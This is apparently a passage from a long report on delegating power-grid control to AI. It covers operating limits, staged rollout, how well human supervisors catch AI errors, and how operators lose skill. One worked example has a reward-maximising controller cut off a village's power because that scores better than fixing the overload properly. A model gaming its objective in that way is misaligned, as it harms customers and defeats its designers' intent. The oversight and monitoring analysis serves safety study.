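These warnings are a reason to be careful about connecting a learned controller to vital equipment, but also a reason to automate the defence, because people may be too slow to stop an automated attack. According to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026), the FBI wants organisations to contain such attacks automatically while keeping human approval for payments. However, a defence system that automatically disconnects any device that behaves oddly could remove healthy equipment during a disturbance,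 much as Amazon's health checks did.

### Controllers that follow the wrong goal

A controller can also cause harm by doing exactly what its designers asked for. Amazon's clean-up program had a rule to delete very old plans. The rule was meant to remove plans that nobody was using, but it was based only on age, so the program deleted a plan that was still in use.

With fixed automation, engineers can at least read the rule and look for such gaps. A controller trained by reinforcement learning searches for whatever earns the highest score, so it may find a gap that no engineer has thought of. Suppose a controller earns 10 points for each step in which no line is overloaded. It loses 1 point for every megawatt of demand it cuts off, and it loses points for the cost of changing generators' output. When a line is overloaded, the controller can fix it in two ways. Changing the generators' output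 would lose 6 points and leave a score of 4. Cutting off a village that uses 5 megawatts would leave a score of 5, so the controller cuts off the village.

The designers could raise the penalty for cutting off customers, but they would have to guess the right figure for every situation. It would be safer to forbid the controller from disconnecting customers without a person's approval, and to have separate equipment enforce the ban.

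### Operating envelopes

A ban of this kind is part of an operating envelope, which is useful because it doesn't depend on why the controller went wrong. The same limit stops a bad action caused by a software fault, an unusual winter, a badly chosen reward or an attacker, provided the attacker can't also change the limit. Sharma and Pursiainen note that the EU's AI Act calls, where relevant, for constraints that a high-risk system can't override, and that international technical guidance discusses placing non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment.

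Limits on speed are useful as well as limits on size. AWS uses load balancers to spread traffic among servers. After its outage, it announced a cap on how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when health checks fail. Most of the equipment then stays in service even if the checks are wrong.

Even if each controller has a limit, their combined changes may be too large for the grid. If each of the 100 regional controllers may change its region's generation by 50 megawatts at a time, and a shared flaw makes all of them cut output by that much at once, the grid loses 5,000 megawatts without any controller breaking its limit. That is about two and a half times the generation that Spain lost in the three disconnections before its collapse. A grid would therefore need a limit on the total change as well. The envelope also relies on measurements, and it can't prevent harm from inaction,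 because a controller that ignores a rising voltage stays within its permitted actions until the grid fails.

### Diverse models

A grid could use several models instead of one. Suppose ten different models each run ten of the 100 regions, and each model has its own flaw that appears on one day in 1,000. Ten regions would then fail together about every 100 days. The average would still be one regional failure every ten days, but all 100 regions would almost never fail at once.

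The benefit depends on the models having different flaws. In a 1986 experiment, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students independently write 27 versions of one program, then ran each version on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have by chance, because the programmers had trouble with the same difficult parts of the problem. Those programs were conventional software, but AI models trained on the same records or in the same simulator could easily share blind spots too.

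Diversity also means that staff must test and maintain ten models instead of one, and the models may interfere with one another where their regions meet. Pairing one learned controller with a simple fixed rule requires less testing and maintenance, and the rule is unlikely to share an error that the controller learned from its data.

### Staged rollout

CrowdStrike sent its faulty rule to customers without a staged rollout. It now tests each new rule on a small group of machines, then releases it to wider groups, waiting between releases, and can withdraw the rule if problems appear. Customers can also choose when to install it. If the company had begun with 1% of the machines that crashed, and noticed the crashes before going further, the rule would have crashed 85,000 devices instead of 8.5 million.

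Gradual release is cheap and works very well for flaws that appear soon after installation, but it is much less useful for dormant ones. CrowdStrike's mismatch sat on customers' machines for five months, and a gradual release of the original software would not have revealed it. Similarly, a grid controller that passes through all its release stages during a mild spring has not been tested in a heatwave or an ice storm. Simulated emergencies can partly make up for this, and CSIS recommends trying new tools in realistic test environments before wide use, but engineers can simulate only the emergencies they think of.

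Language-model agents are an even harder case, because an agent that behaved well in 10 regions may behave differently when 90 other agents are acting on the same grid.

### Manual fallback

Stewart and colleagues suggest that AI actions with serious consequences, such as automatic grid protection, may need both a fallback system and a manual mode, while a utility can automate customers' energy reports more freely. At Amazon, people were the last resort. They repaired the address records, but they had hours to do it, and the data remained intact in the meantime. For events like the last 90 seconds in Spain, the fallback has to be fixed automation that is already running.

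Changing over can itself be dangerous. At 15:42, FirstEnergy's operators and IT staff discussed a full restart of the control system but decided against it because the grid was already in a precarious state, they didn't know how long the restart would take, and they would have had even less information while it ran. A company needs to be able to switch off its AI controller without losing its screens and alarms, and it should practise doing so when nothing is wrong.

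Manual fallback also requires staff who have kept the skill to run the system. In the example with independent faults, a company rarely has to run more than two regions by hand on the same day, so it might keep enough trained staff for two. After a shared fault, it would need enough staff for 100 regions.

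## Whether human supervisors catch the AI's mistakes

An AI controller can stay within every limit and still do the wrong thing. The usual safeguard is a person who watches it and steps in when necessary. This works only if the person notices the mistake in time, and decades of experiments suggest that people often don't.

### What a supervisor needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a supervisor needs four things to be effective: the power to change what happens, enough knowledge to see when and how to do so, control over their own attention and actions, and the intention to reduce the risk. A supervisor whose stop button doesn't work lacks the power to change what happens. Even a conscientious supervisor lacks control over their attention if the job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.

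Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) add in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that supervisors must receive the relevant information early enough, notice it and interpret it correctly. Supervisors also need the authority and skill to act, and an action that can still help.

Oversight can fail when any one of these is missing. FirstEnergy's operators had no alarms in 2003, operators at Milford Haven had too many to interpret, and operators in Spain had no time to connect their spare reactors.

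Gaube and colleagues work through the example of air traffic control, in which AI forecasts traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, predicts each aircraft's path, warns of possible collisions and recommends new routes. The table compares their description with the five requirements.

| Requirement | What controllers have | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Radar, flight records and pilots' reports to compare with the AI's predictions | Controllers may struggle to tell false alerts from real ones |
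| Power | Authority to change or override a recommendation, or switch off a faulty function | Controller and supervisor may be unclear about who should act |
| Time | Several minutes' warning of many problems | Aircraft can't stop and wait, and heavy traffic leaves less time for checking |
| Competence | Long training, including in the AI's known limitations | A new route may solve one conflict and create another |
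| Motivation | Direct responsibility for the aircraft in their sector | Frequent false alerts may wear down their attention |

Air traffic controllers have two advantages over someone who only watches an AI. They check its output while directing aircraft, so they already know the traffic. Their supervisors can also split a busy sector between two people. But the air traffic example describes how oversight is meant to work and doesn't measure how many of the AI's errors controllers catch.

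### Watching for rare errors

In 1943, the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why radar operators on its aircraft were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. For more than two hours, Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial in equal steps and report the occasional double step. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes that even highly motivated people couldn't keep up their attention without making mistakes.

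In Mackworth's vigilance experiments, performance fell after the first half hour. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or prevent the decline, but that urging people to pay more attention had no effect. In a later experiment, 30-second breaks every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. A company that wants alert supervisors should therefore change their schedule rather than remind them how important the job is.

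Psychologists still disagree about what declines. People may become worse at telling a signal from the background, or they may see it as well as before but become more reluctant to report it when in doubt. They may also look away or start daydreaming. Klein and Feltmate point out that someone who stops watching for a while reports nothing, which can look in the data like a mixture of the first two problems.

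People are also more likely to miss something they are watching for when it is rare. In one experiment that Klein and Feltmate review, a row of six discs appeared every two seconds, and participants had to report when one disc was slightly larger than the rest. The share of rows with a larger disc ranged from 2% to 36%, and participants detected a smaller proportion of these discs when they were rarer. A good AI controller might make an error in 0.1% of its actions, a twentieth of the lowest rate in that experiment.

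These experiments apply best to an operator on the loop, who has little to do while a reliable controller runs the system, and less well to one who is also switching equipment and talking to field crews. The busier operator, however, has less time to check the AI.

### Taking over after a failure

A supervisor who notices that the AI has failed may still have trouble taking over. Engineers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. In a 1995 study, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people an expert system, an early kind of AI program, to help with a navigation task. When the program failed, people who had left more of the work to it understood the situation less well and took longer to decide what to do. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to the change from working on the problem to passively watching.

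A later meta-analysis of 18 experiments on different degrees of automation found the same trade-off. It used a rank correlation, which is +1 if performance always improved as automation increased, −1 if it always got worse, and 0 if there was no consistent pattern.

| Performance | All experiments | Experiments that went from automating analysis to automating the choice of action |
|---|---|---|
| While the automation worked | +0.51 | +0.68 |
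| Manual control after it failed | −0.34 | −0.90 |

More automation therefore improved performance on ordinary days but worsened it when the automation failed. The researchers called this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees have farther to fall. The effect was greatest when machines began to choose the action as well as analyse the situation, perhaps because people who choose for themselves have to keep track of what is going on. A grid company would make this change if it went from using software for contingency analysis to letting an AI pick the remedy.

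However, the figure of −0.90 comes from at most six experiments, and most participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same pattern among expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scope simulator and didn't find it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment hadn't properly tested the prediction. Jamieson and Skraaning are also wary of using data from simpler tasks to predict how people will perform in complex systems because, like Perrow, they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones.

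Testing experts in a realistic simulator is much closer to control-room conditions than giving students a laboratory task. But one experiment that finds no effect can't rule one out, particularly for failures that operators have never practised. It is still unclear how much professionals lose when a machine makes their choices.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two kinds of error that result. In an omission error, the person does nothing because the machine gave no warning, as happened at FirstEnergy. In a commission error, the person follows bad advice despite evidence against it. For example, a grid operator would make a commission error by approving an AI's plan to switch out a line when the screen showed that the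 neighbouring line was already full.

Experts make these errors too, and people keep making them even after training and explicit instructions to check the machine. London police who used live facial recognition believed its matches were correct three times as often as they were.

More scepticism doesn't necessarily help. Judges in several parts of the United States often overruled software that recommended releasing defendants before trial, but typically made the outcome worse. Green concludes that people are bad at telling which of an algorithm's recommendations to reject. Staff at a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania were an exception, and overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

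Infrastructure operators may do better than judges at catching an AI's mistakes because they can compare its advice with physical measurements, whereas a judge can't look up whether a defendant will commit a crime next month. But these checks take time. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or on the kinds of mistake the AI tended to make. The workshops were about how people experienced the job, so they can't show which approach catches the most errors.

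People may also disengage if they have no real say. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt that they knew less about the situation and had less to do with the crash. An operator who has to approve an action within seconds, with no alternative, might feel the same way. However, this finding doesn't show whether people in that position miss more errors.

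### Do people and AI do better together?

Requiring human approval assumes that an AI and a person together will do better than the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone tested this assumption in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) by combining the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as an operator in the loop would.

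On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how much results vary) above people alone, but 0.23 below either people or the AI alone, whichever was better. So a company that cared only about the measured score would have done better to let the stronger of the two work alone.

When people alone did better than the AI, combining the two improved on people's performance by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI alone did better, adding a person lowered its performance by 0.54 standard deviations.

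Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

For every 1,000 hotel reviews, people changed at least 40 more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. With the birds, they corrected at least 170 more answers per 1,000 than they made wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI.

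The argument for delegating control to an AI is that it can do something operators can't. If so, operators may also be poor judges of its decisions, and requiring their approval may make the average decision worse. Operators who are better than the AI can check it well, but then the company has less reason to delegate.

Studies of newer AI show the same overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier review. People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations above people alone. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. This second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, and those experiments may not be typical. Results also varied widely between experiments.

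The main reason to have a person supervise an AI running a power grid is to stop rare disastrous errors, and an average score can hide that benefit. Suppose an AI gets 990 of 1,000 actions right, and one of its ten errors would black out a city. A supervisor who stops that error but also blocks 15 good actions lowers the number of correct actions to 976. The company would still want the supervisor. The meta-analyses show that people can't be relied on to improve an AI's ordinary decisions, but they don't measure how often people stop the rare disastrous ones.

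### The arithmetic of approval

Suppose an AI controller proposes 1,000 actions a day, one of them wrong, and a person has to approve each one. The reviewer catches 80% of the errors and wrongly rejects 2% of the good actions.

On an average day, the reviewer catches 0.8 errors and rejects about 20 good actions, so only one rejection in 26 is correct. Each year, 73 errors get through, compared with 365 if nobody checked.

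If each check takes 30 seconds, a reviewer needs 8 hours and 20 minutes to do 1,000 checks without a break. Cummings and Mitchell cited studies in which people performed worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. If the reviewer were busy only 70% of the time, the work would take almost 12 hours, so the company would need two reviewers for one controller.

The reviewer could try to reject fewer good actions, but would then miss more errors. Signal detection theory, which psychologists also use to study vigilance, describes this trade-off. It measures how well a person can tell errors from good actions as:

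d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of good actions rejected)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal, or bell-shaped, curve. For this reviewer, d′ is 0.84 − (−2.05), or about 2.9. A change in attitude alone leaves d′ the same, so the reviewer's choices look like this:

| Attitude | Errors caught | Good actions rejected | Good actions rejected per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quicker to approve | 63% | 0.5% | 5 |
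| As in the example | 80% | 2% | 20 |
| More suspicious | 95% | 10.6% | About 105 |

A reviewer whose rejections turn out to be wrong 25 times out of 26 will probably come under pressure to approve more. Only better information, more time or more skill would reduce both wrongful rejections and wrongful approvals.

The reviewer blocks about 25 good actions for each error caught, so review is worthwhile only if a wrong action does more than 25 times as much harm as a blocked good one, even before counting the reviewer's pay. Review is clearly worthwhile for a line switch that might start a cascade, but it may not be for a small voltage adjustment that the AI could repeat five minutes later.

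Human review becomes harder to justify as the AI improves. If only one action in 10,000 were wrong, the reviewer would block about 250 good actions for each error caught. The reviewer would probably also catch fewer than 80% of the errors, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer.

### False assurance

Green is mainly concerned with what happens when lawmakers assume that human oversight works. He examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other policy documents on governments' use of algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, but an agency can get around this restriction by having an employee click "approve". Others protect employees' discretion to overrule the machine, although people often use it badly. The strictest require "meaningful" oversight, but none of them defines the term precisely.

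He argues that such rules can do harm by making a flawed algorithm look safe enough to use. Wisconsin's supreme court, for example, had concerns about a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, but allowed courts to use it in sentencing because judges could overrule it. The rules can also shift blame from the agency's leaders to the employee who had the final say.

A grid regulator could make the same mistake by approving an unreliable controller because an operator must confirm every action. In the worked example, the operator would still let through 73 bad actions a year. If the regulator wouldn't accept a controller that made 73 uncorrected errors a year, requiring an operator's confirmation doesn't make this one acceptable.

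Green recommends that an agency first explain in writing why it should use the algorithm and provide evidence that its employees can oversee it. The public would have to review and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead. He thinks governments shouldn't use an untrustworthy algorithm even with human oversight.

His evidence comes mostly from decisions about individuals, such as whom to detain, and an infrastructure operator usually has better measurements and quicker feedback. An operator could also accept his argument and keep the supervisor, since catching 80% of errors would be useful as long as nobody assumed that the supervisor caught them all.

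### Reviewing fewer actions

One response to Green is to have people review only the actions that could do serious harm. If 20 of the 1,000 daily actions fall into this group, a reviewer could spend ten minutes on each and finish in under three and a half hours. Ten minutes would be enough time to look at the measurements and question the AI's reasoning.

The other 980 actions would go ahead unchecked. If errors are spread evenly, 98% of them would be in that group, so the company has to be right that they are minor, even in combination.

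Some experimental evidence supports dividing the work this way. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people and AI did better together when each handled different parts of a task. The researchers caution that this is only a correlation. The 2024 analysis found just three experiments that had assigned the parts in advance.

Sterz and colleagues describe a related method that sorts cases by how uncertain the AI is. The AI produces a list of possible answers that has, say, a 95% chance of including the right one. If the list contains only one answer, the AI acts on it; otherwise a person chooses from the list. On certain tasks, people who chose from such a list made more accurate decisions. A grid controller could use this method to refer doubtful cases to the operator, but it would still act alone when its list contained a single wrong answer. The 95% figure also depends on conditions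 resembling those in which engineers calibrated the system, and they are least likely to do so in an unusual emergency.

### Testing supervisors with planted errors

A company can measure how many errors its supervisors catch by adding deliberate mistakes to the AI's proposals. If a supervisor approved one of these mistakes, software would have to block it from reaching the equipment.

Suppose the company plants ten errors a day for 20 days and the supervisor catches 160 of the 200. The estimated catch rate is 80%, with a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. Estimating the rate from real errors would take much longer, because only 20 would occur in that time and the company might never learn about some that the supervisor missed.

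Planted errors might also keep supervisors alert. They would make errors about 11 times as common, and telling supervisors their results would give them the feedback that helped in Mackworth's experiments. Mackworth's subjects were watching a dial rather than reviewing an AI's decisions, so this evidence is indirect. A good score might also be falsely reassuring, because engineers can plant only the kinds of mistake they think of, and a supervisor may do worse on real errors once the planted ones stop.

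### Checking proposals with a simulation

The third option is to have a simulation of the grid test every proposal and send only the suspicious ones to a human reviewer. Suppose it flags 90% of the wrong actions and 2% of the good ones. The reviewer would then see about 21 proposals a day instead of 1,000, and about one in 23 would be wrong instead of one in 1,000. At ten minutes each, the work would again take about three and a half hours.

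Engineers already have most of the tools to check each of an AI's actions in simulation before it takes effect. Contingency analysis works in a similar way, and eGridGPT's design includes this step. According to Gaube and colleagues, air traffic organisations often run a changed system in simulation for several weeks without an incident before they use it. But this tests a new version of the software, not each decision it makes afterwards. The argument for checking every action rests more on engineering practice than on trials that count how many AI errors simulation and a reviewer catch together.

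The simulation also has to be independent of the AI. If both use the same faulty valve reading, or neither has data on the output of rooftop solar panels, the simulation will approve the AI's mistake and the reviewer will never see it. A company could reduce this risk by also sending the reviewer a random sample of the approved actions. It could also plant errors, including some based on wrong measurements, to test the simulation and the reviewer together.

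## Loss of skill and understanding

Reviewers need to know how the grid behaves to check an AI's proposals, and a company that returns to manual control needs staff who can still run the grid themselves. Years of delegation could weaken both abilities.

People may lose the manual skill to run the system, for example to bring a high voltage down without overshooting. They may also lose working knowledge of how it behaves, such as that reconnecting a lightly loaded line tends to raise the voltage. Finally, they may lose the ability to explain what the controller does, such as why it switched out a particular line at 14:05.

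People can lose one kind of skill or understanding and keep the others. Someone who has supervised a machine for years may still handle the controls smoothly but no longer recognise what an odd set of readings means. A planning engineer may know the network thoroughly but be unable to run an operator's desk. An operator who practises every week may have lost no skill and still not know why a neural network chose one line over another.

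### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known argument that automation erodes skill comes from *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983). She wrote about process plants and aircraft, where the automation followed fixed rules.

1. Designers think operators are unreliable, so they automate everything they can.
2. Operators keep the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. Mostly, they watch the machine and take over when something unusual happens.
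3. Manual skill fades without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots back and forth. After years of watching, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner.
4. Knowledge fades too. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result.
5. Taking over also requires a picture of what the plant is doing at that moment. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to form one, but an emergency allows no such preparation.
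6. Operators take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual and have less.

The most reliable automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. Bainbridge also pointed out that former manual operators were supervising the first automatic plants, which therefore relied on skills that the next generation would never acquire.

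A grid company could lose the ability to run its grid by hand without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose an AI takes over from 60 operators who learned manual control, 8% of those remaining leave each year, and their replacements learn only to supervise the AI. After ten years, 26 of the original operators remain, and after 20 years, 11. Those 11 would be the only people able to teach manual control, and they would be 20 years out of practice.

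Bainbridge drew on general findings about memory and skill, and offered few measurements of the skill and knowledge that working operators had lost. Her argument also assumes that operators must take over in emergencies the automation cannot handle. An AI that handled emergencies as well as ordinary days would leave them few such cases. But the programs in RTE's grid contests failed in some emergencies, and a company would hand those cases back to its operators.

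### Restarting a grid after a blackout

Bainbridge noted that a plant may run and shut down automatically while people still start it up by hand. The equivalent job on a grid is a black start, which restores power in roughly four stages after a total blackout.

1. A few power stations, such as some hydroelectric ones, start by themselves. Most others need outside electricity for their pumps and controls.
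2. Operators send power along a line to a larger station so that it can start. The line carries very little load, so its voltage tends to rise and they have to hold it down.
3. They reconnect customers in small blocks as the generators' output grows.
4. They build up several separate islands of supply, and join two of them only when their voltages and frequencies match and their waves are in step.

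Small mistakes matter far more than usual when operators restore power after a blackout. Suppose the governors let the frequency fall by 5% as a generator goes from no load to full output. On a 50-hertz grid with 30,000 megawatts of generation, reconnecting 20 megawatts of customers lowers the frequency by less than 0.002 hertz. On an island with one 200-megawatt generator, it lowers the frequency by 0.25 hertz. Homes that have been without power for hours may also draw twice their normal load, because every refrigerator and heater starts at once. The frequency would then fall by 0.5 hertz to 49.5, the level at which Spain's automatic load shedding began in 2025.

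Very few operators have ever done a real black start, but they practise its component tasks every day: holding voltages, switching lines, and matching supply to demand with a colleague on the telephone. In Spain, where restoration lasted into the early hours of the next morning, operators had to combine these tasks under pressure. If an AI took over routine voltage control and switching, the people supervising it would do these tasks for the first time in years during a blackout. The AI might not be able to help them, since a fragmented grid is very different from the one it was trained to run, and the communication links it relies on may have no power.

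### What airline pilots forget

Pilots have worked with advanced automation for decades, and researchers have tested what they can still do without it. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and switched off different aids.

The pilots' hand-flying was mostly sound. When they flew arrivals without the autopilot or the display that tells pilots how to steer, they left their assigned course on only one of 48 occasions. They missed more of their assigned speeds by hand than with the autopilot, but the difference on arrival was not statistically significant. They had much more trouble with tasks that required them to keep track of the flight and interpret their instruments.

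| Task without the usual automation | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Fly to a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Find the point at which to abandon a landing | 7 of 16 |
| Fly the correct heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |
| Hold altitude when one altimeter is wrong | 12 of 16 |
| Avoid a stall warning when all airspeed readings are wrong | 15 of 16 |

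Only one of the 16 pilots completed the navigation tasks without an error. All of them said that something was wrong with the altimeter, but five did not visibly check the working one on the other side of the cockpit, and all five strayed from their altitude.

Lack of practice alone doesn't explain the difference. Only two of the 16 pilots ever practised flying with all the aids off, yet the group kept that skill. None practised navigating by radio beacon, and they made frequent errors at it. Casner and colleagues cite a 1971 study with the same pattern, in which pilots who hadn't flown for four months could still handle the controls but had lost much of their grasp of procedures.

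Nobody had tested these 16 pilots earlier in their careers, so the experiment can't show how much skill they had lost. Some may never have been good at diagnosing a false airspeed. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more also made more navigation errors, which could reflect inattention that day as well as faded skill.

The results are discouraging for control rooms, because operators rely mostly on the abilities the pilots had trouble with. They keep track of a changing system, recall the next step in a procedure and decide which reading to distrust, and they do little that resembles steering. However, the experimenters had told the copilot not to point out problems. Operators work in teams, and a colleague might suggest checking a second instrument.

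### What doctors lose when they use AI

The most direct evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced this software in late 2021. The centres then used it on some days but not others.

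In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). With the AI on, the rate was 25.3%, which was not significantly different from the original rate after adjusting for differences between patients.

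The AI may not have caused the whole decline. Poland suspended its national screening programme during the study, and the centres filled the time with patients from their waiting lists, so they did almost twice as many of these examinations as before. Three months is also a short time to forget a skill practised for an average of 27 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they worked without the AI, which is a change in habit more than a loss of ability.

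A later trial found no lasting decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

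| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for the mix of patients, neither group's results after using AI differed significantly from its results before. Pedersen and colleagues think the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect may disappear once the AI is removed. Another possible reason for the difference is that the experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from the software. If they largely ignored it, they would not have come to depend on it.

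Other evidence is limited. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' unaided detection rates did not fall after AI was introduced. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, called this result reassuring. But doctors can improve over three years for many reasons, which could hide a loss of skill.

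If the Polish and Norwegian results are both right, people do worse without AI while they are used to having it, then recover. If an AI controller failed, operators would have to take over while still used to relying on it, as in Poland, without the weeks of readjustment that people had in Norway. Operators also might not know that the AI had failed, whereas the Polish doctors knew when it was off.

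No published study appears to have tested the same grid, rail or process operators before and after a machine took over their work. Such a study would not be hard to run. A company could give all its operators a set of simulated faults, introduce the AI in half of its control rooms, and repeat the test every year with faults the operators have not seen before. Without such a study, any estimate of how much skill control-room operators lose is a guess based on pilots and clinicians.

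### Intellectual debt

Practice can preserve skill and working knowledge, but it doesn't help operators explain a controller's decisions if nobody ever knew how it reached them. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, calls this intellectual debt. The debt begins when people use an answer that works without knowing why it works, and ends if they find the explanation later. In a 2019 essay for the New Yorker, he gave the example of aspirin, which doctors prescribed for decades before anyone could convincingly explain its effect.

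Relying on a single system that nobody fully understands may do little harm. The AI that cools Google's data centres chooses settings nobody could fully justify, but staff can measure the temperature and return to the old rules. Zittrain worries more about systems that use one another's output. He describes two booksellers whose programs priced the same textbook on Amazon. One set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, and the other at 1.27059 times. Each round therefore multiplied the price by about 1.27, and it eventually passed $23 million. Each rule was sensible alone, and both were simple enough for a biologist who noticed the prices to work out. Two learned models might push prices up in the same way without following any rule that an observer could work out.

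On a grid, correcting an error in one model could cause a power shortage if nobody understands how other models have adapted to that error. Suppose one model forecasts demand and always predicts 300 megawatts too much. A second model, which schedules power stations, has learned to schedule 300 megawatts less than the forecast. Nobody knows it does this, because the schedules have always been right. If engineers then correct the forecast, the second model will still subtract 300 megawatts, and the grid will be short by that amount the next day. Among ten models that all exchange data, a similar failure could occur in any of 45 pairs, and effects could also pass through three or more models.

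Fixed automation can also create intellectual debt, where people rely on a system without knowing why it works. Everyone who knew the reason for a relay setting from 1985 may have died. But it is easier to recover that understanding by reading the setting than to work out why a neural network produces its outputs.

### Drills, simulators and AI teachers

To keep operators' skills from fading, Bainbridge suggested letting them control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift. An operator who works 15 twelve-hour shifts a month and runs the system manually for one hour of each gets 180 hours of practice a year, and the AI still has control for eleven-twelfths of the time. Operators might welcome the manual work. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the staff from switching to manual control.

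Operators need simulators to practise for emergencies, and NERC already requires restoration training every year. A crude simulator is enough to teach how a system generally behaves, but training fast reactions requires an accurate one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training to teach general problem-solving strategies instead of fixed responses. The pilots' results support her view. Those who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline training did no better in the simulator than those who didn't, and Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures.

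People could also learn from AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned colonoscopy with AI later performed it better than those who had trained conventionally. There were only six of them, however, and the inexperienced doctors in Norway showed no clear lasting gain. Google's operators learned useful practices from the AI that recommended cooling settings, but they were applying each recommendation by hand. Someone who only watches an AI act may learn less. Bainbridge suspected that this could happen even with a very good display, because people remember information better when they have had to work to understand it.

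A language model could explain a controller's decisions in plain words, but a fluent explanation may not be the real one. If the explanation is that the controller switched out a line because a transformer was overloaded, engineers can rerun the decision in a simulator without the overload. If the controller still switches out the line, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. Many such tests would reduce some of the intellectual debt, but each takes staff time, and a controller that acts every five minutes makes decisions faster than anyone could test them.

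No individual has ever understood a whole grid, so defenders of delegation can also reply that there was never much understanding to lose. The people who set relays, forecast demand and plan outages have long relied on one another's work. But each part had someone who understood it, and those people could combine what they knew. Investigators did this after the blackouts of 2003 and 2025, tracing each from one piece of equipment to the next. They could trace less of a blackout if several of the pieces were learned models whose behavior even their suppliers couldn't explain.

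### Whether people could take control back

Skilled staff are not enough if the system itself has changed. For example, two parallel power lines might each be able to carry 1,000 megawatts. Under manual control, each carries at most 500, so that if one fails, the other can take the full load. If a line can stand 140% of its limit for one minute, and an AI controller can reroute the excess within that minute, the company can run each line at 700 megawatts and deliver 1,400 instead of 1,000.

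The region comes to depend on the extra power as a data centre opens and an old power station closes. If the company later finds a flaw in the AI and wants its operators back in charge, it has to return to 1,000 megawatts, because even operators who have kept up their skills couldn't reliably reroute 400 megawatts in a minute. The region then loses 29% of its supply over those lines.

The company depends on the AI's speed, not on its learning. Grid companies already use fixed automation that disconnects chosen generators or customers when a particular line fails. Such a rule might let this company keep some of the extra capacity without the AI, but it would have to be in place and working before the AI was switched off.

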